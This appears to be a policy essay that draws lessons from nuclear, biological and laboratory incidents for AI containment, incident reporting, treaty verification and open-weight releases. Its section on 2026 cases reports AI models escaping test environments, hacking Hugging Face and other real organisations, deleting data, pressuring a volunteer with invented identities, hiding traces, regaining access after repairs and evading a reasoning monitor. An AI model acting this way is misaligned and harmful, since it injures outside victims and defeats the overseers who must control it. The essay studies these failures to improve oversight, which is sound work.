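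Since 1990 governments have also graded nuclear events on an international scale from 0 to 7, with each level meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The rating depends on harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse released no radiation, but it was still rated 3 because so little protection against an accident remained. Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident 4 and took a month to raise it to 7, the same rating as Chernobyl.

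The Soviet government said nothing publicly when the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away. Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify the IAEA and its neighbours "forthwith" if an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border, but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. A companion treaty helps countries ask each other for equipment and experts.

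The United States formed what is now called the Nuclear Emergency Support Team in the mid-1970s, after an extortionist falsely claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. The team sends weapons scientists who use radiation detectors to search for a device, work out how it is built and help disable it. Their search is probably easier than one for an escaped AI would be, because they are looking for one object in one place.

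### How SARS and foot-and-mouth disease got out

SARS, a severe lung disease, killed nearly 800 people in an epidemic that ended in July 2003. In spring 2004, the virus escaped from the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. A graduate student who had worked there fell ill on March 25. Her mother, a doctor who looked after her, caught the disease and died. A nurse at a Beijing hospital also caught it and infected five more people, but she survived. A second researcher at the institute fell ill too.

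Chinese officials announced a suspected case on April 22, four weeks after the student's first symptoms, when tests on the nurse pointed to SARS. They traced the infection through the nurse's patients to the student and the institute. Officials closed the institute, quarantined its staff and monitored about 1,000 people who might have been exposed. The outbreak ended in May with nine known cases and one death.

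Investigators concluded that researchers had treated some virus to kill it, then carried it out of the high-containment room to work on in an ordinary laboratory. The treatment had not killed all of it, and nobody had checked properly, so live virus left the room without any leak through the walls.

Sick cattle on a farm in Surrey, England, were the first sign of a foot-and-mouth outbreak in 2007. Vets learned of them on August 2, and the next day tests confirmed the disease, which rarely affects people but spreads quickly among livestock. The government banned the movement of farm animals nationwide the day the tests came back. Genetic tests soon matched the virus to a 1967 strain that hardly existed outside laboratories. A government research institute and the vaccine maker Merial both used that strain at a shared site in Pirbright, a few miles from the farm.

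Investigators could not prove exactly how the virus travelled. They thought live virus in waste water had probably leaked from old, damaged drains, and that lorries from a building site had then carried contaminated mud past the farm. People on the site had known for years that the drains needed work, but had disagreed about who should pay.

Officials lifted the restrictions in early September. Within days they found the disease on another farm, and genetic comparisons showed that it had been spreading unnoticed in between. It eventually reached eight sites and cost Britain about £150 million.

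The air filters and sealed doors at these laboratories could not stop a researcher from carrying a tube out or water from running down a drain. People outside the laboratories were the first to notice both escapes, as happened with the most serious AI case of 2026.

### The AI cases of 2026

Some AI models broke through a barrier in 2026. Others used an internet connection that their testers left open by mistake or provided on purpose.

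| Case | How the model got out | Who noticed | Reported harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, disclosed in April | Broke out, as instructed | A researcher, from the model's email | None |
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Broke out, without being told to | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Stolen login details, code and internal data |
| Four Anthropic cases, the earliest in January | Misconfigured test environment | Anthropic, up to about seven months later | Break-ins at real organisations |
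| OpenAI model tested by Irregular, disclosed in August | Misconfigured test environment | Irregular, a testing company | Break-in at one website |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Testers allowed internet access | The institute, after three days | None found |

In the Mythos Preview test, Anthropic told an early version of the model to try to escape a restricted computer and message the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. The posts were more worrying than the escape, which Anthropic had requested to test the model's ability.

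In OpenAI's July case, the models had no such instruction. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, with some protections switched off. The models were supposed to solve exercises inside an isolated environment, but many looked for the answers elsewhere. Starting on July 8, they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems between July 11 and 13. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the case, reports that about 1,200 agents shared what they found on an improvised message board.

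Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Its security team cut off the attackers' network access on July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face reported the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and went public on July 21.

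The models took login details, four private code collections and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a later update that the models had also used four exposed accounts on other services.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents overloaded and disabled the system they were misusing. OpenAI's technical report says the company made repairs on July 5 and 6 and resumed the tests on July 7. The models escaped again the next day. British officials had made a similar mistake after Pirbright, when they lifted restrictions before finding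 all the infected animals.

OpenAI has since locked away the research model, tightened its network controls, and added monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It says this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if on-call staff do not respond. That would not have helped on June 27, when staff responded but made the wrong decision. For such cases, OpenAI is writing rules on what staff must escalate and who can order a shutdown.

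For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the models' behaviour. Air accident investigators, by comparison, work for a government agency and do not need an airline's invitation to investigate.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Within two days it found that models had broken into three real organisations, in one case as early as April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

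Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but carried on, downloading user data and deleting records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model stopped when it identified its target as real.

Anthropic first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic (2026) reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model usually continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The open connection explains how the models got out, but it doesn't explain why they ignored signs that they were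 harming strangers.

The follow-up also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic has hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside testers. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had a similar problem when an OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

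In 10 of 122 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so none had escaped from isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

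By late August Meta had announced a containment failure too.

### A 24-hour duty to report

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a reporting system more than a year before these cases. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The company might argue, for instance, that the model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid.

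An incident would then be any event that weakens one of those claims. This definition covers near misses, as nuclear reporting does, and gives staff something specific to check an event against. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order all relevant companies to improve their security.

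A company could try to avoid having to report by claiming very little. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would probably work, but it would make the system much more like a licence. Ortega also does not say how strong evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim, and companies and officials would surely argue about that.

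The proposal's bigger gap is that it covers only publicly released models. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Ortega notes that companies could also write security cases for internal use, and the events of 2026 make this look essential.

Existing rules are slower or narrower:

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
| --- | --- |
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours |
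| California's 2025 law | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's law, in force from 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights |

The revised FRONTIER Act would only set a minimum, so states could keep stricter reporting deadlines. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody, would not meet that definition. A separate clause covers some models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

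A 24-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference after OpenAI's alert on July 19, since the company told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after. It would have mattered more on June 27 if it had covered near misses inside a company, because the government could then have heard about the suspicious activity two weeks before the breach. Officials, too, might have let the test continue, but they could at least have asked why agents were misusing the system.

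Reports of one company's mistake would also warn others. Irregular's faulty test environments affected both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the first known break-in happened in January. But a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help until someone notices the incident, so a reporting law would also need to require monitoring. AISI, a government body, also needs a deadline, because it took six days to tell OpenAI what GPT-5.6 Sol had done.

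### What could an emergency team do?

The models in these cases ran on computers controlled by their developers or testers, who could switch them off, but even then a full shutdown can take time. OpenAI began stopping the hacking test on July 19 but did not find and shut down the last running version of the research model's family until July 29. A team sent to help would need an accurate list of every copy in use and the authority to stop them all.

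If a thief has copied the weights, nobody can recall them. The best chance of destroying the copy comes in the first hours, when it may still be on a rented server whose owner can delete it. After that, responders would be looking for a few servers that could be anywhere. If a foreign government had the copy, responders could do little except identify what the model is good at and help likely targets fix their weaknesses.

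A stolen or escaped model that ran itself would need a steady supply of computing power, and therefore money or hijacked machines. Responders could ask cloud companies to close its accounts, banks to block its payments, and software makers to fix the flaws it was exploiting. They would need cooperation in many countries within hours. No 2026 case tested any part of this response, and Anthropic says none of its models tried to copy itself out.

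The closest precedent is the fight against malicious software. In 2009 security companies and internet registries worked together against Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of computers. Infected machines looked for new instructions at 250 web addresses a day, so the group took control of those addresses first. The worm's creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group blocked most of these too, but infected computers stayed online for years.

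Conficker's creators needed weeks to respond, but an AI model might need only minutes. The comparison with pathogens is limited here because the SARS virus could not learn that Beijing had closed an institute and change its behavior in response. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board in a different form after the July repairs. On July 19, agents running another model found tools that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the same system. Agents also obtained login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool that day.

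Responders to an AI escape should assume the model may be able to read their messages. They would need separate communication channels, logs the model cannot alter, and a plan to close its accounts and network routes all at once. Publicity helps in an epidemic because people who know the symptoms can come forward, but in an AI escape, officials might have to warn likely victims privately first and publish the details only after the model has lost access.

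People responding to an AI incident also have advantages that doctors lack. Computers can record every action, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events within hours. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. An emergency team should get approved access to a capable model before it needs one.

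AI monitors can also be fooled. Anthropic found that a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

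## International control and inspection

An emergency team cannot delete a stolen model from a server in a country that refuses to help. A government that restrains its own AI companies may also fear that rivals will keep developing the technology. Treaties could address both problems, and American officials proposed one for nuclear technology within a year of Hiroshima.

### The plans of 1946

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, former head of a large public power agency, finished a plan for international control of atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the advisers who wrote most of it. They thought inspection alone would fail because, as long as countries could legally own uranium plants, inspectors would have to guess what each plant was for.

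The advisers therefore proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium from the mine onwards and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Any country running such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also have spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive lead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Countries could still have run power reactors on fuel treated to make it useless for bombs, but that treatment never became practical.

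President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to deliver somebody else's plan, so he changed it. On June 14 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a rival plan five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
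| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous plants | International ownership | International ownership or management, with mining and refining left to private industry | National ownership |
| Punishment | No automatic penalties | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not settled | No veto on atomic matters | Veto kept |
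| American bombs | Given up at the end of a series of stages | Given up at the end of a series of stages | Destroyed within three months |

The Acheson–Lilienthal advisers relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch thought a treaty without sure punishment was worthless, and made the Security Council veto his main issue. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, replied that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the Council did.

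The order of the steps in Baruch's plan mattered more. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making them. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both. The United States could have abandoned the plan after the survey. It would also have learned where to bomb.

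These terms help explain why the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. In December the commission approved the plan ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so the plan failed.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials did not fear an arms race because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore quickly, but the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Officials who now expect a long American lead in AI have a similar reason not to bargain, and could be making a similar mistake.

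An AI treaty would also face the conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival would reveal where the important data centres are, and perhaps how their models work. A country behind in AI would be unwise to reveal its data centres in return for a promise that the leader would slow down later.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. Countries that gave up the bomb and accepted inspection got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Hatz summarises a study of nuclear history by Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, who argue that the bargain became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

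*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA checks compliance. A government first declares its nuclear facilities, their layout and the material they hold. Inspectors check that the buildings match the declared layout, then check the material records every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly the material could be made into a bomb. Seals and cameras monitor the facilities between visits.

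Inspectors must watch for large thefts from a few containers and small thefts from many. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the government wants to take 8 kg. If it empties four cans, an inspector who quickly weighs every can will notice. If it takes 20 grams from each of 400 cans, a quick weighing may miss the loss, so inspectors also measure a random sample very precisely. Measuring five cans would give them about a 92% chance of picking at least one tampered can. The IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance with the most sensitive materials.

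When the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access. If it still cannot confirm that the material is in peaceful use, it can refer the country to the UN Security Council without having to prove that anyone is building a bomb. But the treaty sets no penalties, so the Council has to agree on a response, which any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto.

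Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted these inspections throughout the 1980s. It also ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The IAEA checked what governments declared and had little ability to look for anything else. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that few countries could build everything a bomb required. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that it had come close to building a weapon.

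Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that the IAEA approved in 1997. Countries that adopt it must also declare sites such as uranium mines and centrifuge factories. Inspectors can visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium. They still depend heavily on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Adopting the protocol is voluntary, and the checking is slow. For 2021, the agency had not finished checking 60 of the 132 countries with both agreements for undeclared nuclear activity.

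No country has acquired a nuclear weapon while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none is known to have tried to take a bomb's worth of material from an inspected facility. But seven members pursued weapons, and the older inspections missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. In 1992 inspectors caught North Korea understating how much plutonium it had extracted, but the programme continued. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining.

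Inspectors using the Additional Protocol later found unexplained uranium particles at three sites in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the agency lost track of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade.

Baker notes that the strongest version of the IAEA system has had no known major failure, but concedes that this version is nearly untested, because almost no country has pursued a bomb while subject to the Additional Protocol.

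The terms are also unequal. The five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons and choose which of their civilian plants the IAEA may inspect. They offered to accept these inspections because other countries feared that being inspected would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI. An international agency would share the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate their frontier developers properly. Only countries that passed could import advanced chips. This is a strong incentive for a country that cannot make its own chips, but a weaker one for China, which is building its own chip industry. The proposal would also let the countries that control the chip supply decide who gets to develop frontier AI.

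### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. The Soviet government had helped negotiate the convention and vastly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

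On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. The American government suspected the truth within a year, but in 1988 Soviet doctors were still persuading some Western scientists that contaminated meat was the cause.

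A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in 1991 and left suspicious but without proof. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been on April 2. Nearly all of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

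In 1995 negotiators began working on adding declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected their draft. It argued that the inspections would miss violators while exposing American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspection body.

The American objection was partly valid, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and its owners can sterilise it before an inspector arrives. Inspections are least useful against a small group with a few flasks, but the Soviet programme was so large that regular visits would probably have made it much harder to run.

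### What AI inspectors could see

The difference in scale between the Soviet biological weapons programme and a few flasks also matters for AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that nuclear-style international control may suit dangerous AI if it takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that people can monitor. If dangerous AI is widely accessible, the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model.

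| What a treaty might restrict | What inspectors could check | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Production, sales and serial numbers | Good for new chips, worse for those already sold |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling and power supply | Good for large sites |
| Large training runs | Computer records, network traffic and power use | Promising, but the technology is unfinished |
| Algorithms | Documents and interviews | Poor, since researchers can carry ideas in their heads |
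| Copied weights | Files on declared computers | Very poor, since copies could be anywhere |
| Small-scale use | Little without searching ordinary computers | Very poor |

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, argues that inspecting large training runs is manageable. The main obstacles would be secrecy, cost and a lack of legal powers, which are similar to those nuclear negotiators overcame. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were based. Under a later treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through a soft cover that hid the design. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

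For the argument to hold, engineers must first develop ways to check chips without exposing private data or models. Governments must also set up a limited inspection system that they can strengthen quickly when that becomes politically possible. Baker did not predict that governments would do either.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods that might be used to check compliance when a project uses thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying.

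An inspector might use these methods together. The operator declares what it trained and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspector picks a stretch of the training at random, repeats it on a trusted computer and checks that the result matches the saved copy. The inspector then uses power readings to estimate how much computing the whole site did. If the declared work accounts for only 80% of that estimate, the operator has to explain the rest.

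This resembles plutonium accounting and has the same weakness. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips is uncertain by 5%, the operator might hide the work of 5,000 chips within that margin of error. Random repeats wouldn't detect work that the operator never declared.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews could begin much sooner, but they work only if somebody knows about the violation and is willing to talk. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people may be involved in a secret project and able to expose it.

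Another approach is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this approach as promising because the limit would be relatively hard to fake and could probably use existing technology. But developers are learning to split training between distant sites, and the approach depends on them continuing to build models in roughly the current way.

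### Finding the hidden data centres

Relying on checks at declared sites, even perfect ones, would repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq if a country could train its models elsewhere. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine three tasks: controlling the chips at known sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

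The other two tasks have reliable last resorts, but finding secret data centres does not. If inspectors cannot tell what a known data centre is doing, they can cut its power. Governments can halt chip production if they cannot track new chips, because only a handful of factories make the essential parts.

Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that owned them, and attributed 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The 10^26-operation training run in the earlier example would need 29,000 chips, less than 1% of those 3.4 million. A government with spies and legal powers could do better than Epoch, which looked only for large sites.

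Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site just under that limit could finish the same training run in about 290 days. If training efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, then after little more than a year a site that size could train an equally capable model in 100 days. Inspectors would then have to find a building that looks like many ordinary ones.

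This is the strongest technical doubt about an AI treaty, and it is a reason to act early. If governments could track every new chip from now on, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Each year without tracking adds chips that inspectors would later have to find. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer chips and legal and commercial obstacles, so the real task would be harder than they describe.

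Early action would still do nothing about copies of existing models, so governments would need other defences against their misuse. An inspection system could realistically slow the largest new projects, or confirm that rivals had tested theirs.

### Sabotage as an alternative

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals will honour an AI treaty without a threat of force. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any project aimed at dominance. They could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, hack the data centre's cooling or power systems, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because data centres are easy to attack. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in.

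They want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build large data centres far from cities. A state could also threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, which would help it tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Inspection remains important, but states would accept it because they fear attack rather than because a treaty requires it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. In the AI version, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, relying on uncertain intelligence about a gradual process. There is no agreement on how capable a model must be to justify an attack. A government afraid of acting too late might attack a harmless project, possibly in a country with nuclear weapons.

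The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is also discouraging. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq went on to build the much larger secret programme that inspectors found ten years later, though historians disagree about how much the raid contributed to that. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. The 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did far more damage, but inspectors lost much of their access as a result. An AI developer might recover faster from an attack if it had a copy of the model's weights elsewhere.

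Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with good security. A laboratory that reached RAND's level 5 could keep out foreign spies, so rival states could no longer see what it was building or quietly disrupt it. They would be left with cruder attacks and more reason to fear the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep weights from terrorists and small hostile states, but strong defences would also shut out the great powers whose spying is supposed to keep the standoff stable.

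Sabotage could still give countries more time in an emergency, and its proponents do not expect the standoff to last for decades. But if it permanently replaced an agreement, it would depend on rivals correctly assessing each other's secret projects for years.

### Where diplomacy stands

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", to use outside testing, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

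President Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that month. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that some people close to the leadership take the danger seriously, but it is not an offer to admit foreign inspectors.

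Baker's advice to begin with a limited system suits these conditions. American and Chinese engineers could test monitoring devices together at one small data centre that holds nothing secret, without either government accepting a limit on its AI. The IAEA's inspectors began with research reactors and took more than thirty years to gain broad powers to look for undeclared sites.

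## The effect on open research and open-weight models

A company that publishes its model weights can no longer control who has them, so strict containment would end open-weight releases of frontier models. Many AI researchers think this would be a serious loss, and some doubt that it would make anyone safer.

### The case for openness

Their argument has four premises. AI is useful almost everywhere, so restricting it sacrifices far more benefits than restricting plutonium does. Outsiders find faults that developers miss or hide, but only if they have access to the models. If only a few companies may hold frontier models, those companies will keep the knowledge and the profits, and decide what everybody else can do with AI. The restrictions would add little safety, because someone in another country will soon release a comparable model anyway.

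AI's usefulness is a good reason to leave most models open, but a weaker reason to release every ability of the newest ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to the developer. Hugging Face needed a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the July break-in, because commercial models blocked the attack data. Nuclear power is useful too, and governments let companies run reactors but tightly control enrichment.

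Outside scrutiny has a decent record of finding weaknesses in AI models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to search for strings of gibberish that make a chatbot answer questions it is meant to refuse. The search requires the weights because it calculates how each small change to the question would shift the answer. Many of the strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. Closed developers therefore learned of a weakness from research that depended on weights others had released, although attackers could read the same paper.

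But publishing something does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. The Heartbleed flaw was in the public code of OpenSSL, which much of the web used for encryption, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Weights are much harder to read than code. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that some research, such as tracing the source of a model's biases, needs the training data, which many open-weight developers withhold.

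The worry about concentration is partly about markets, including the charge that licences favour large firms, and partly about who sets the rules. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will refuse to do. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, they share its faults. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models and describes very large savings once an open-weight model can do a task. But the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks, and most users of open-weight models choose from a small number of them.

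Open weights do not remove the need for chips either. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes and require three servers with eight H100s each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the 24 chips cost $72 an hour. A university group probably could not afford this all year, but it could for an experiment, and so could a criminal gang.

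### How far behind are open-weight models?

If other developers soon release an equally capable model, restricting a model only delays access to its capabilities. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry as a whole seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

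A delay of four to ten months is ample time to fix a web browser but far too little to replace the world's encryption. That delay is an average, and it may vary widely between abilities. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents (65.7% against 66.4%) but remains behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws.

The gap also depends on how well containment works. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through fraudulent accounts, and that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If these accusations are right, better enforcement would make the gap longer. The argument that someone will release a comparable model anyway therefore depends partly on controls staying as weak as they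 are today.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging each release by its marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to the harm people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. The 25 authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which benefit from open models, but the test does not favour either side. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps.

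A recent experiment shows how the test works. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

| Step | The Firefox experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Specify the threat | An attacker reads a published fix, works out the flaw, and attacks users who do not have the fix yet |
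| Existing risk | Skilled programmers can already do this by hand |
| Existing defences | Automatic updates |
| Added risk | Attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using a model whose developer cannot cut off access |
| Difficulty of defending | Moderate: developers can deliver fixes sooner or publish them later |
| Uncertainty | This was an experiment, and closed models might do the same for anyone who gets past their protections |

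In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. The Firefox result weakens that view, since the attacker learns about the flaw from the defender's fix. But the danger lasts only until users get the update, so delivering updates faster would remove much of it.

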